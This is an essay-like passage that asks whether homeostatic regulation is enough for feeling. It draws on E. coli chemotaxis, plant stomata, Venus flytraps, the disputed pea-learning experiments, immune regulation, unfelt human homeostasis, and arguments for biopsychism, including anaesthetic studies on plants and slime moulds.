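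*Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* (Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues, 2010) describes recordings in which the bacteria adapted slowly after attractant was added and much faster after it was removed. A sudden loss of attractant therefore causes only a short tumble, after which the cell can swim off again.

Other published adaptation times come from models and differ widely. Barkai and Leibler's reference model takes about ten minutes to adapt to a very large dose, while a simulation in *Bacterial Chemotaxis in a Traveling Wave Attractant Environment* (2025) adapts in 27.9 seconds. These times depend on the parameters the modellers chose, so they are not measurements of *E. coli*.

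Real cells also return to A₀ less exactly than the equation predicts. Neumann and colleagues found that the return became increasingly incomplete at high concentrations, most likely because the receptors were running out of sites for methyl groups. A heater with integral control fails in the same way when the night is too cold for full power to be enough. The effect is visible in how the cells swim. According to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, runs last equally long on average across a more than thousandfold range of aspartate concentrations, but about twice as long as normal in a strong solution of serine, another amino acid.

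This failure to regulate the signal may benefit the bacterium. Neumann and colleagues found that serine and cysteine slow the growth of *E. coli* at roughly the concentrations where adaptation to them breaks down. They suggest that natural selection may have favoured the breakdown because it keeps the cells from gathering where these amino acids would harm them. This explanation is speculative.

### What the shared control law proves

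A heating controller can correct temperature errors, keep a record of past errors by adding them up, and return a room to 20 °C when the weather changes without anyone adjusting it. These abilities are therefore not unique to living things, and if any of them were sufficient for feeling, the controller would feel something.

The bacterium and the heater could obey the same equation and still differ in ways that might matter to feeling. An equation describes how some quantities change, but not what they are quantities of. A pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation, even though only the pendulum has a weight on a string.

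When a bacterium adapts, the activity of a signalling pathway returns to its resting level, and this activity can be normal in a cell that is starving. Many chemotaxis experiments use MeAsp, a chemical that resembles aspartate and attracts *E. coli* although the cell cannot use it as food. A bacterium in a uniform solution of MeAsp and nothing else would adapt, resume its usual pattern of runs and tumbles, and run out of energy. The process still counts as homeostasis, but what it regulates is a signal, and the cell's survival depends on other things.

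Solms's theory would give absurd results if he applied it to receptor activity. The arrival of food would feel unpleasant because it pushes activity away from A₀, and the fading of the response would be a relief. Solms has no reason to apply the theory there, because it is about needs, and the cell does not need its receptors to be at A₀ in particular. But before applying the theory, he must say which regulated variables are needs, and this cannot be determined from the control law.

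The heater and the bacterium also differ in where the controller comes from. A person chooses the thermostat's set point, a factory makes its sensor, and an electrician replaces it when it breaks. *E. coli* makes its own receptors, CheA, CheR and CheB, and replaces them using materials and energy it takes in. The cell also partly determines its own set point, because A₀ depends on how much of each enzyme it has made. Running the controller uses energy too. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) describes research, tested on *E. coli* receptors, that relates the speed and accuracy of adaptation to the energy the cell uses.

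Self-production distinguishes a bacterium from a thermostat. But it concerns how the controller came to exist and keeps existing, and connecting it with feeling takes a further argument. Enactivists offer one based on precariousness, the condition of a system whose processes would run down without the activity of the whole.

### Movement driven by metabolism

Bacteria can also regulate their movement in a way more closely related to survival. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish chemotaxis that responds only to chemicals at the receptors from chemotaxis that also responds to the state of the cell's *metabolism*, the chemical reactions by which it gets energy and builds its parts. In the simplest kind, which they call *metabolism-based*, a product of metabolism acts directly on movement, without specialised sensors.

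Early experiments gave biologists good reason to think that *E. coli*'s attraction to chemicals did not depend on metabolism. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that the bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not use and ignored others that they used extensively. Some mutants could still digest a chemical but were no longer attracted to it. However, other researchers later found that *E. coli* does move towards glycerol, one of the foods Adler thought it ignored, but only if it can use oxygen. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, most chemotaxis seems to depend on metabolism, and blocking the use of one food removes the attraction to that food alone.

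Egbert and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much of this behaviour a very simple metabolism could produce. Each simulated cell takes in an energy source and a raw material, which a catalyst uses to make more of itself. The catalyst also steadily breaks down, so a cell without resources loses its metabolism. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. The model has no receptors, CheY or methylation.

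In this model, a well-supplied cell tumbles almost in place, while a deprived one runs and tumbles away at random. When the researchers spread 100 cells evenly over a square containing one rich patch, the cells gathered in the patch. They did not gather if another usable food was available everywhere, because they tumbled too often to travel. In a square with two kinds of food, when the researchers added a chemical halfway through that made one food unusable, the cells drifted away from that food and kept gathering at the other. Cells also moved away from a chemical that interfered with metabolism, although they could not detect the chemical itself.

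A cell's history could also affect what attracted it. In one experiment, cells could use the food on the right-hand side only if they had a second ingredient, which was available only on the left. Cells that had passed through the left-hand strip later gathered at the food, while the others did not. The last experiment had two resources and a poison, and the cells gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

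A simple mechanism can make a cell's movement depend on how a chemical affects that particular cell at the time. Egbert and colleagues imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Their cells would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, while a cell relying on receptors would need to evolve special machinery to do the same.

Thompson cites this model and gives bacterial chemotaxis as an example of *adaptivity*, a system's ability to regulate its states according to whether they bring it closer to the point where it can no longer hold itself together. The example is convincing for cells whose metabolism influences their movement, but less so for the receptor pathway, which responds to MeAsp much as it does to aspartate. Evolution has matched the receptors to chemicals that are usually good for the cell, but the pathway does not detect whether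 a chemical is benefiting the cell.

Real bacteria probably respond to both their surroundings and their metabolism. *E. coli* can still perform a kind of chemotaxis without most of the usual pathway, and fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggest that fumarate might act as the catalyst in their model, though nobody had tested this when they wrote. In later simulations, reported in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found situations in which a simple cell that responded only to its surroundings, or only to its metabolism, failed to do what would keep it alive longer. A simple switch between the two responses was enough to combine them.

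The metabolism-driven cells have no integral control, since nothing in them adds up past errors or returns the catalyst to a fixed level. They still move in ways that tend to keep their metabolism going. The receptor pathway does have integral control, but it can work perfectly in a starving cell. So a system can have integral control without regulating its own survival, and vice versa. A homeostatic theorist who thinks that feeling has to do with survival can reasonably ignore integral control and count only the regulation of variables that the system's own existence depends on. An ordinary thermostat would not qualify, since it works just as well in a cold room as in a warm one.

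The narrower condition still does not explain why anything should feel good or bad. In the model, a shortage of catalyst is bad for the cell and leads it to move on, but the whole process consists of one chemical changing the probability of one movement. The condition also leaves open whether machines qualify. The cells that Egbert and colleagues studied were programs whose metabolism was a list of numbers and whose swimming used no energy, so the theorist must still say whether simulated survival meets the condition.

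## Plants, immune systems and the unfelt regulation of the human body

A homeostatic theory can exclude the thermostat by counting only the regulation of variables that a system's own existence depends on, but it still includes plants. A plant that loses too much water dies, and it grows its own pores and pumps to control the loss. Immune systems also regulate, and they do so inside animals that feel, but few people think an immune system itself feels anything. The human body regulates its blood sugar and blood pressure all day without the person noticing.

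### Stomata and the Venus flytrap

A leaf takes in carbon dioxide through microscopic pores called *stomata* and loses water vapour through the same pores. Most plants lose several hundred molecules of water for every molecule of carbon dioxide they turn into sugar. Closing the pores saves water but reduces the leaf's supply of carbon dioxide.

Each pore lies between two guard cells. In the light, pumps in their membranes push hydrogen ions out, which makes the inside of the cells more negative and draws potassium in. Water follows by osmosis, and the cells swell and bend apart, opening the pore. When the soil dries out, the plant makes more of the hormone abscisic acid, which opens channels that let negative ions escape from the guard cells. Potassium and water leave too, the cells go limp and the pore closes. The pores also respond to carbon dioxide inside the leaf, opening when its concentration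 is low and closing when it is high, which is ordinary negative feedback.

On a bright afternoon during a drought, these influences conflict. Light and a shortage of carbon dioxide favour opening, while abscisic acid favours closing, and the width of the pore depends on their combined effect on the ions in the guard cells. So a plant can trade one need off against another using only ion flows in pairs of cells. A theorist who thinks that trade-offs between needs make regulation felt must therefore have a more demanding kind of trade-off in mind.

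The Venus flytrap also avoids waste, by responding to how many times it is touched. An insect that bends one of the six sensory hairs between the trap's two lobes sets off an electrical impulse called an action potential. According to *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation*, a second impulse within about 30 seconds snaps the trap shut. Further impulses from the struggling prey cause the plant to produce jasmonic acid, a hormone that makes the trap seal itself and release digestive juices. A raindrop or a bit of debris that bends a hair once usually doesn't close the trap, and an empty trap doesn't waste its enzymes. *Venus flytraps' metabolome analysis discloses the metabolic fate of prey animal foodstock* credits Böhm and colleagues, among others, with finding that the number of impulses also serves as an estimate of the prey's size and food value.

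The flytrap responds to impulses, and one slow touch can be enough to close it. Although people often say that it counts touches, it doesn't need anything like a number. Suppose each impulse adds 1 to some stored quantity, the quantity halves every 30 seconds, and the trap closes when it reaches 1.5. A single impulse is never enough. A second impulse 10 seconds later brings the total to about 1.8 and closes the trap, but after a minute it would bring the total to only 1.25. The stored quantity works like the running total in a heating controller, except that it leaks away over time. According to *Biological computation*, the trap accumulates electrical charge, larger traps have a higher threshold, and no neurons take part.

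### Can peas learn?

Some biologists think plants do more than this. *The CBC theory and its entailments*, which defends the view that every cell is conscious, calls the data for plant sentience "compelling" and cites evidence of valenced sensation, decision-making, learning and communication. Researchers have tested learning more directly than the other three.

The experiments copy Pavlov's, in which a dog that regularly hears a bell before being fed comes to salivate at the bell as it does at food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, used blue light in place of the food and a breeze from a small fan in place of the bell. Each of 45 pea seedlings grew in darkness at the foot of its own Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and the light ran together for half an hour, and the light shone alone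 for half an hour. The fan and the light were always in the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and in opposite arms for the others. The light kept changing arms between sessions, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would appear next.

By the fourth day the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed in the dark, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 got the fan without the light, placed so that a plant that had learned the association would grow into the opposite arm. Of the seedlings trained with fan and light together, 62 per cent grew towards the fan, while 69 per cent of those trained with the two apart grew away from it.

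With 13 plants in each group, these percentages mean that 17 of the 26 grew as learning would predict. If each plant were equally likely to grow either way, 17 or more would do so about one time in twelve, so the count alone is weak evidence. The evidence for learning comes from the contrast with the controls. If untested seedlings always grow towards the last light, something must have turned those 17 plants the other way. That could have been learning, but the fan might instead have disrupted growth towards the light, leaving the direction to chance.

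Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, raised this possibility and repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 203 plants in the four main groups. In the original study, the two people who ran the experiment had also scored the plants. In the repeat, an observer with no other part in the work scored them while the experimenter was in another room. Markel found no significant difference between the plants tested with the fan and their controls, whether the fan and light had been together in training (p = 0.335) or apart (p = 0.387). The original study reported p-values of 0.0027 and 0.0017 for the same comparisons.

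Markel's control seedlings also had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, whereas all the original controls had done so. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that this made the replication unsuitable for testing learning, just as food that did not reliably make a dog salivate would be no use for teaching it about a bell. They suspected that light had leaked between the mazes, which stood closer together than their own. They had seen something similar in a second experiment, where seedlings trained at the wrong phase of their daily cycle neither grew reliably towards the light nor showed any learning.

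In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel conceded that the closer spacing had raised the background light, but argued that most of the light reaching each seedling still came from its own maze. He considered the original result the surprising one, because experiments on growth towards light usually light plants from one side for three hours or more, whereas these peas got an hour from a steep angle, after earlier sessions that had often lit the other arm of the maze.

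Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment was a poor test of whether peas can learn, because its light was a weak stimulus. But their own evidence depends on controls that always grow towards the last light, and Markel could not reproduce that. The replication therefore weakens the original finding more than the idea of plant learning, which Markel explicitly left open. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Markel's as the only attempt on record. The University of Murcia describes another replication, which is preregistered and uses the original team's seeds and method. It adds time-lapse photography, because the opaque tubes had prevented anyone from watching the plants grow.

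Another experiment looked for learning in a plant's gene activity rather than in the direction it grew. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports pairing ultrasound with drought in a single training period. Five days later, one stimulus alone produced the gene activity that normally followed the other. If the result holds up, it is a kind of association, but gene activity is even further than growth from anything that looks like feeling.

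### Would learning show that plants feel?

Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, think the dispute over peas is irrelevant, because Pavlovian learning does not require consciousness. Their best evidence is an experiment on rats. The experimenters cut the spinal cord in the upper chest, disconnecting the lower part from the brain. A day later they repeatedly gave the leg a mild shock just before giving the tail a shock that naturally dulls its response to heat. After this training, the leg shock alone made the tail slower to flick away from heat. In another experiment, a leg connected only to an isolated cord came to stay raised for longer when lowering it brought a shock.

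If a severed spinal cord feels nothing, learning of this kind is no evidence that a pea plant feels. Mallatt and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt the dominant view that the cord feels nothing. Someone who thinks every cell is conscious would reject that view, but couldn't then use learning to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

The same paper compares the signals that follow injury in plants and animals. In humans, the slow nerve impulses travel at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. The corresponding signals in plants travel at about a millimetre per second, fade with distance, and can recur only after ten minutes to several hours. These differences count against the claim that plants have something like a nervous system. They are weaker evidence against plant feeling, since nobody has shown that a feeling must be fast. A more relevant difference is that conscious animals' brains have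 extensive two-way electrical signalling between regions, and nobody has detected such feedback in plants.

Some defenders of plant sentience don't need the learning experiments either. *G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* suggests that cognition and consciousness may be separate biological systems, so a plant could feel without any higher cognition, even if it failed every test of learning. The two sides agree, for opposite reasons, that learning need not settle whether plants feel. *A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) argues more generally that listing the ways plants resemble sentient animals in behavior or structure cannot advance the debate.

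Recent work has mostly separated plant cognition from plant feeling. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, attributes a minimal, non-conscious cognition to organisms that combine several signals according to context, select flexibly among responses, use information from beyond the present stimulus and adjust as a whole. Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, go further in their terminology, proposing that plants have an "emotion system" that coordinates their responses without feeling. They deny feeling because plants have no brain. That is a reasonable position, but a homeostatic theorist who uses it against the overgeneration objection must explain why regulation can't be felt without a brain. Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, make a simpler point that doesn't depend on feeling requiring a brain: plants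 need not be either hardwired or sentient. Guard cells, which respond flexibly to several conditions at once through ion channels, are a good example of this neglected third possibility.

### Inflammation, fever and the beehive

Inflammation starts when cells resident in a tissue, such as macrophages, encounter molecules typical of microbes or molecules spilled from damaged cells. The macrophages release signalling proteins called cytokines. Nearby blood vessels widen and leak, which makes the tissue red, warm and swollen, and white blood cells called neutrophils squeeze out through the vessel walls. These cells release more cytokines, which attract more neutrophils.

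This positive feedback would wreck the tissue if nothing opposed it. Macrophages also release interleukin-10, a cytokine that suppresses production of the others. The neutrophils soon die, and macrophages that swallow their remains switch to releasing signals that promote repair. As inflammation rises, cytokines acting on the brain also lead the adrenal glands to release more cortisol, which suppresses inflammation throughout the body. The immune system tends to return healthy tissue to a state with very little inflammation, although it holds no single variable at a fixed value.

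Cytokines also raise the body's target temperature in a fever. They cause cells lining the brain's blood vessels to make prostaglandin E2, which alters the activity of temperature-regulating neurons in the hypothalamus. Ibuprofen lowers a fever by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to make prostaglandins.

When an infection raises the body's target temperature to 39 °C, a patient at 38 °C feels cold. Once the infection subsides and the target drops back to 37 °C, the same patient feels hot at 38 °C. This counts in favour of homeostatic theories, because the feeling depends on which way the body is trying to move its temperature and not on the temperature alone. Singer and Damasio include fever among the departures from balance that people feel, and they note that the vagus nerve connects the brain with immune tissue. The immune system can thus affect how the patient feels by sending signals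 to the nervous system, without being a second subject that feels ill.

Immune systems are an especially awkward case for enactivists, who call a system *autonomous* if its processes enable one another and would run down without the whole. Thompson observes that the immune system and insect colonies are both candidates for autonomy, yet we do not think of either as a sentient individual. The enactive argument could apply to both, because it derives sense-making from autonomy and the ability to adapt, not from having a cell membrane. Thompson concludes that if all life is sentient, something beyond autonomy and sense-making must make it so.

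A honeybee colony keeps the part of the nest that holds the brood at about 35 °C. When the nest is too warm, workers fan their wings and spread droplets of water, which cool it by evaporating. When it is too cold, they press against the brood cells and shiver their flight muscles. Workers differ in the temperature at which they start fanning, so the cooling increases gradually as the nest warms, much as the output of a proportional controller does. Each bee may feel something, but the claim that the colony feels hot is a further and much stranger one, and Mallatt and colleagues doubt that collective consciousness exists at all.

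An enactivist could reply that feeling requires an autonomous system that also has a metabolism and builds its own boundary, as a cell does. This would exclude the immune system, which is not a separate living thing in that sense, and probably the colony, but the enactivist would then have to explain what a boundary contributes to feeling. Thompson's point also relies on our not thinking of these systems as sentient, which is weaker evidence about whether colonies are sentient than about what people believe.

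### What people feel of their own regulation

Humans offer firmer evidence than plants or colonies because people can report what they feel. Much of the regulation in their bodies happens without their noticing.

Fasting blood glucose in a healthy person is about 4 to 5.5 millimoles per litre. People do not feel it rise after a meal, and if it drops too far, the body starts to correct it well before they feel anything. The pancreas cuts its output of insulin at about 4.5, and the body releases the hormones glucagon and adrenaline at about 3.8. A person usually feels shaky, sweaty and hungry only when glucose falls to around 3. Some people with diabetes who have had repeated episodes of low glucose lose these warning symptoms, so they do not feel a shortage that another person would.

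Blood pressure is a more instructive example because the nervous system constantly monitors it. When a person stands up, half a litre or more of blood shifts towards the legs and abdomen. Stretch sensors in the large arteries of the neck and chest signal the change to the brainstem, which speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels within seconds. The person may feel dizzy if the correction comes too late, but otherwise does not notice it. A person can also have dangerously high blood pressure for years and feel well. So a nervous system can sense and regulate a vital variable without the person feeling it.

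Thirst is hard to miss. A rise of only about 2 per cent in the concentration of the blood makes most people want to drink. Singer and Damasio describe a small brain region, the subfornical organ, that lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain and so can detect the blood's salt level directly. Drinking relieves thirst within minutes, before the body has absorbed most of the water, so the relief comes while the blood is still too concentrated. This complicates any theory on which pleasure simply follows the variable back to its set point.

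The contrast between felt and unfelt regulation is sharpest for the gases in the blood. Carbon dioxide in the arteries normally has a pressure of about 40 millimetres of mercury. A rise of a few millimetres roughly doubles a person's breathing, and if the person can't breathe more, it soon causes air hunger, the desperate feeling that comes from holding one's breath. Oxygen normally has a pressure of 80 to 100 millimetres, and breathing increases little until it has dropped to about 60. The extra breathing then flushes out carbon dioxide, which weakens the main signal for air hunger.

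People can lose consciousness from lack of oxygen without feeling short of breath. Swimmers who breathe hard before a long dive lower their carbon dioxide and may black out before they feel the need to surface. Workers who enter a tank full of nitrogen can collapse after a few breaths, because they continue to breathe out carbon dioxide normally. Singer and Damasio list lack of oxygen among the homeostatic states that people feel. People do sometimes feel it as breathlessness, but they often mistake its early effects for tiredness or even good spirits.

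In ordinary suffocation, carbon dioxide rises as oxygen falls, so an alarm that responds mainly to carbon dioxide works well even though the body's most urgent need is for oxygen. This complicates Solms's example of the animal in the burning building. The animal may die from lack of oxygen, but carbon dioxide causes much of its feeling of suffocation. Solms also holds that organisms feel the needs they currently prioritize and are uncertain how to meet. The worker in the tank presents a difficulty for this view, because the worker has an overwhelming need to get out but doesn't feel it.

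### What unfelt regulation proves

Homeostasis without feeling is therefore common inside creatures that do feel. This refutes the claim that regulating a variable is enough to make one feel it, which someone would need in order to argue that a plant feels thirst because it regulates its water. It doesn't refute the broader claim that anything that regulates itself has affect, because a person whose pancreas is regulating glucose still has affect about other things.

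A homeostatic theorist also cannot explain why we feel changes in some regulated variables and not others by saying that the felt variables matter more. Glucose, blood pressure and oxygen are all vital. A fall in oxygen can go unfelt even though it threatens the organism as much as the conditions that cause air hunger.

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue against sentience in single cells partly by appealing to unconscious processing. As Thompson reports it, they point out that humans and other animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate sensing with movement without consciousness, so the fact that bacteria do these things doesn't prove that bacteria feel. They apply the same reasoning to cellular systems that signal departures from homeostasis and trigger corrective responses. They call the assumption that such responses involve something like feeling "an axiom, not an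 argument".

Thompson argues that many unconscious processes in humans, such as the fine adjustments of posture that accompany a deliberate action, occur only because a conscious creature is doing something. He also thinks that unconscious movement in conscious animals doesn't justify inferring that bacterial chemotaxis is unconscious, because a bacterium has a different form of life and we should evaluate it as a whole.

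His example of posture is less persuasive when applied to homeostasis. The pancreas goes on regulating glucose when a person is in a deep coma, and the rat's spinal cord could learn after the experimenters disconnected it from the brain. Neither process depends on consciousness at the time, although both occur in bodies that conscious animals grew. The second part of his reply is stronger. A pancreas is part of an animal, whereas a bacterium is a complete organism that must find food and avoid poison for itself. If feeling belongs to whole organisms, its absence from one of an animal's subsystems shows little about a free-living cell. The evidence for that absence is also indirect, because a person could fail to feel what the pancreas is doing even if the pancreas itself felt something.

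Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument refutes the claim that evaluation or self-correction requires feeling, because the human body contains counterexamples. But it doesn't prove that cells feel nothing. Thompson's reply also weakens one argument that cells do feel. If we can't infer that a bacterium lacks feeling from its resemblance to an animal's unconscious reflexes, we also can't infer that it has feeling from its resemblance to an animal seeking food.

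Thompson also argues that it is legitimate to take as an axiom that sense-making implies sentience, if doing so leads to new models and experiments that improve our understanding of life and feeling. This success would then count as an argument for the axiom. That standard is fair, but the experiments on peas do not yet meet it. They tested whether plants can learn, and a researcher who believed that peas feel nothing could have designed all of them and would have predicted the same results.

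## Accepting that all living things feel

A homeostatic theorist can answer the overgeneration objection by accepting *biopsychism*, the view that all living things are sentient. Bacteria and plants, two of the objection's four counterexamples, then become ordinary cases of feeling. A biopsychist need not say that the immune system feels, because it is part of a living thing rather than a living thing itself, although its cells would feel. A biopsychist can still deny that the thermostat feels, because it is not alive.

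### From Haeckel to the sentient cell

The German biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced the word "biopsychism" in 1892. As Thompson recounts, he placed it between panpsychism, the view that all matter feels, and *zoopsychism*, the view that only the higher animals have a real mental life. Haeckel himself favoured panpsychism. Zoopsychism now usually means the view that among living things only animals are sentient.

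Hans Jonas gave biopsychism a philosophical basis in 1966. An organism constantly replaces its materials, so what lasts is its form, and it must keep obtaining new material or it ceases to exist. Jonas thought that this activity already involves concern, an interest in one's own continuation, even in single cells. He saw concern as the way a metabolizing thing exists, not as a mental state that accompanies metabolism. Thompson points out that Jonas links this concern with feeling but never explains why a thing that works to preserve itself must feel anything.

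Francisco Varela seems to have moved towards Jonas over time. In a conversation with the Dalai Lama in 1987, he called the amoeba sentient because it seeks some things and avoids others, but added that there was "no consciousness of pain or pleasure". By the definition of sentience used here, an amoeba without pleasure or pain is not sentient. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber wrote that life's constant need gives even the simplest organisms a subjective perspective. They did not say whether this perspective includes feeling.

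Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote that every autopoietic cell is conscious, and explained that consciousness in the simplest sense is awareness of the outside world. Nobody denies that bacteria are aware in the sense of responding to chemicals outside the membrane. But if Margulis and Sagan meant that cells feel, Thompson is right that they stated a conviction without arguing for it.

The same ambiguity affects two more recent ideas. In *The Feeling Body* (2014), the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti uses the term "primordial affectivity" for an organism's lack of indifference to its own existence, which she attributes to even the simplest living things. Pamela Lyon and Franz Kuchling argued in 2021 that valence goes back to simple organisms, though their title describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect". They use "valence" to mean the positive or negative value that circumstances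 have for an organism. A bacterium could have both primordial affectivity and valence in these senses without feeling anything.

Arthur Reber and František Baluška hold that sentience began with life and that all living things, and only living things, are sentient. They call this theory the *Cellular Basis of Consciousness* (CBC). *The CBC theory and its entailments* attributes self-awareness and valenced experience to every organism, and adds that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" to cooperate. A more recent paper, *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, also traces consciousness to the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago.

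Reber and Baluška argue partly from behaviour. They think that without sentience a cell could only have fixed reflexes, which would not have let the earliest cells survive in a changing environment. They also think it unlikely that learning, perception, communication and other such abilities each evolved separately as unfeeling mechanisms. Mallatt and colleagues reply that this overlooks how adaptable a cell's physiology can be without consciousness. For example, the sensing system of *E. coli* adapts to very different concentrations of food.

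The evidence for learning is also weaker than the theory requires. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Some bacteria do respond to a change in temperature, for example, as though they expected a change in oxygen to follow. But natural selection can produce this wherever the two changes usually occur together, by favouring mutations that link the responses. The individual bacterium then inherits the link rather than learning it. Robinson and colleagues also argue that a simple system of differential equations can describe bacterial navigation and that this leaves "no place for consciousness". This goes too far, because a complete physical description of a human brain might not mention consciousness either.

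Reber and Baluška's other main argument is the one they call the emergentist's dilemma. If birds were the first animals to feel, they ask, how could feeling have appeared in the descendants of a species that felt nothing? They see no good answer for birds or for any other starting point after the origin of life, so they conclude that feeling began with life. *Neurobiological emergentism* gives the standard reply, that single cells could sense without feeling and that feeling emerged later. *The CBC theory* itself lists flight among the abilities that had precursors in ancient cells, though those precursors did not fly. The paper also acknowledges that its own side faces a version of the dilemma, because the first feeling cell must have come from chemicals that felt nothing. Moving the origin of feeling back by more than three billion years therefore does not make it easier to explain.

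### The argument from life to feeling

Thompson asks whether enactivism gives biopsychism better support than this. He reconstructs the argument in five steps, using "autonomous" in its enactive sense to describe a self-sustaining network of processes.

1. Any system that is autonomous and adaptive makes sense of its surroundings, which means that it responds to events as good or bad for itself.
2. Any system that is autopoietic and adaptive is a living individual. It is also the simplest molecular example of an autonomous, adaptive system.
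3. Sense-making implies motivation and affect. To be motivated is to feel pulled towards some things and pushed away from others, and affect is the good or bad feeling that goes with this.
4. Therefore, sense-making requires motivation and affect.
5. Therefore, anything autonomous and adaptive, including every living thing, has motivation and affect, and so is sentient.

Enactivists already accept steps 1 and 2, and step 4 only restates step 3, so the argument depends on step 3. Thompson calls this step crucial but problematic. He looks for two kinds of support for it and finds neither.

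One kind of entailment is conceptual, as when being a widow entails having been married. If sense-making entailed feeling in this way, it would be a contradiction to say that a bacterium swims away from a poison because the poison threatens its survival, but feels nothing. That claim may be false, but it is not a contradiction. Step 3 can look true by definition because we say that a bacterium is "attracted" to sugar and "repelled" by acid, and we use the same words for people's feelings.

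The other kind of support would be an inference to the best explanation. We might infer that bacteria feel if we could not explain their behaviour nearly as well without assuming that they do. But chemistry already explains how *E. coli* finds food, and adding that the cell enjoys the food does not let us predict any further behaviour. Thompson makes the same objection to the philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone, who argues that anything that moves itself is conscious. A bacterium does move itself, and it may even sense the effects of its movement, but Thompson sees no reason why this should make feeling more likely than not.

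People usually feel some desire or aversion when they pursue a purpose, which makes step 3 attractive. This is evidence that purpose and feeling go together in people, but it gives no reason to think that one requires the other in a cell.

Step 5 also applies to more than organisms. The immune system and the beehive may be autonomous and adaptive, and if they are, step 5 implies that they are sentient too.

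Thompson also describes a different kind of argument, drawn from Jonas, who wrote that "life can be known only by life". A God who knew only physics and chemistry would see molecules moving in a bacterium, but would not recognize the bacterium as a single living individual with purposes. We can recognize it as one because we are living individuals ourselves, and our experience of being alive includes feeling. According to this argument, we therefore have grounds for attributing feeling to everything we recognize as alive. Thompson accepts that the argument is not scientific and that it does not settle, for example, whether a bacterium's sensing feels good or bad to it.

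Even as philosophy, the argument has a gap, because we may need an experience to recognize something that doesn't have that experience itself. For example, a person has to hear to recognize a piano's melody, even though the piano hears nothing. Jonas could answer that recognizing life is different because it means recognizing something as like oneself. But a bacterium could be like us in having purposes and still have no feelings, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

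### Plants and slime moulds under anaesthetic

Step 3 lacks support, which biopsychists could provide by finding something about cells that feeling explains better than chemistry alone. Baluška and Reber suggest the response to anaesthetics as a candidate. These drugs make people unconscious and also make plants and single-celled organisms stop responding, perhaps by removing feeling in each case.

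In 1878 Claude Bernard, whose idea of an internal environment began the study of homeostasis, reported that ether stopped the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, from folding its leaves when touched. According to *Touch, light, wounding* (Pavlovič, 2024), Bernard concluded that every living thing must sense and can be anaesthetized. Charles Darwin had already seen ether and chloroform stop the movements of the sundew and the Venus flytrap.

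Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues revived this research in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements, affect endocytic vesicle recycling* (2018). They photographed plants before, during and after exposure to several anaesthetics. Under the drugs, *Mimosa* leaves, pea tendrils, flytraps and sundew traps no longer moved, either spontaneously or when touched. Ether stopped the flytrap by abolishing the electrical impulses that normally close it. The drugs also hindered the germination of cress seeds and the build-up of chlorophyll in the seedlings.

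Ether stops a Venus flytrap's touch signal from spreading through the trap. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, using plants genetically modified so that their cells glow when calcium rises inside them. They bent one sensory hair every minute. In fresh air, a wave of calcium spread from the base of the hair across the whole trap. After two minutes in ether, the wave reached only the area around the hairs, and after four minutes it did not leave the hair. The hair itself still lit up almost as strongly as before. Once the plants were back in fresh air, the wave began to return after about seven minutes and had recovered fully four minutes later.

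The anaesthetized flytrap therefore still registers the touch, but the signal does not reach the rest of the trap. Ether has a similar effect on nerves. The trap's stillness is not yet evidence that the plant has lost a feeling, because a blocked signal would keep the trap still whether or not the plant ever feels anything. A surgical patient who receives a muscle relaxant without an anaesthetic cannot move either, but may feel everything.

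In *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023) tested an anaesthetic's effect on learning rather than movement. *Physarum* is a slime mould, a single cell that can spread over several centimetres. It grew through a maze of five forks, and at each of the first four the researchers placed an oat flake at the end of the left branch. They soaked the flakes in the anaesthetic propofol for 50 runs and in the oily solvent alone for another 50.

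| Fork | Food on the left? | Went left, solvent only | Went left, propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | yes | 79% | 73% |
| Third | yes | 79% | 54% |
| Fourth | yes | 71% | 59% |
| Fifth | no | 41% | 57% |

Kippenberger and colleagues suggest that propofol may have weakened the slime mould's memory, but they also found that the drug repels it. At a single fork with solvent on one side, propofol on the other and no food, the slime mould chose the solvent 75 per cent of the time. At the maze's second, third and fourth forks, it might have been detecting the flake ahead rather than remembering the last one. Only the fifth fork, which had no flake, tested memory alone, and neither group showed a significant preference there. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that propofol causes amnesia in a single cell, and even weaker evidence about feeling.

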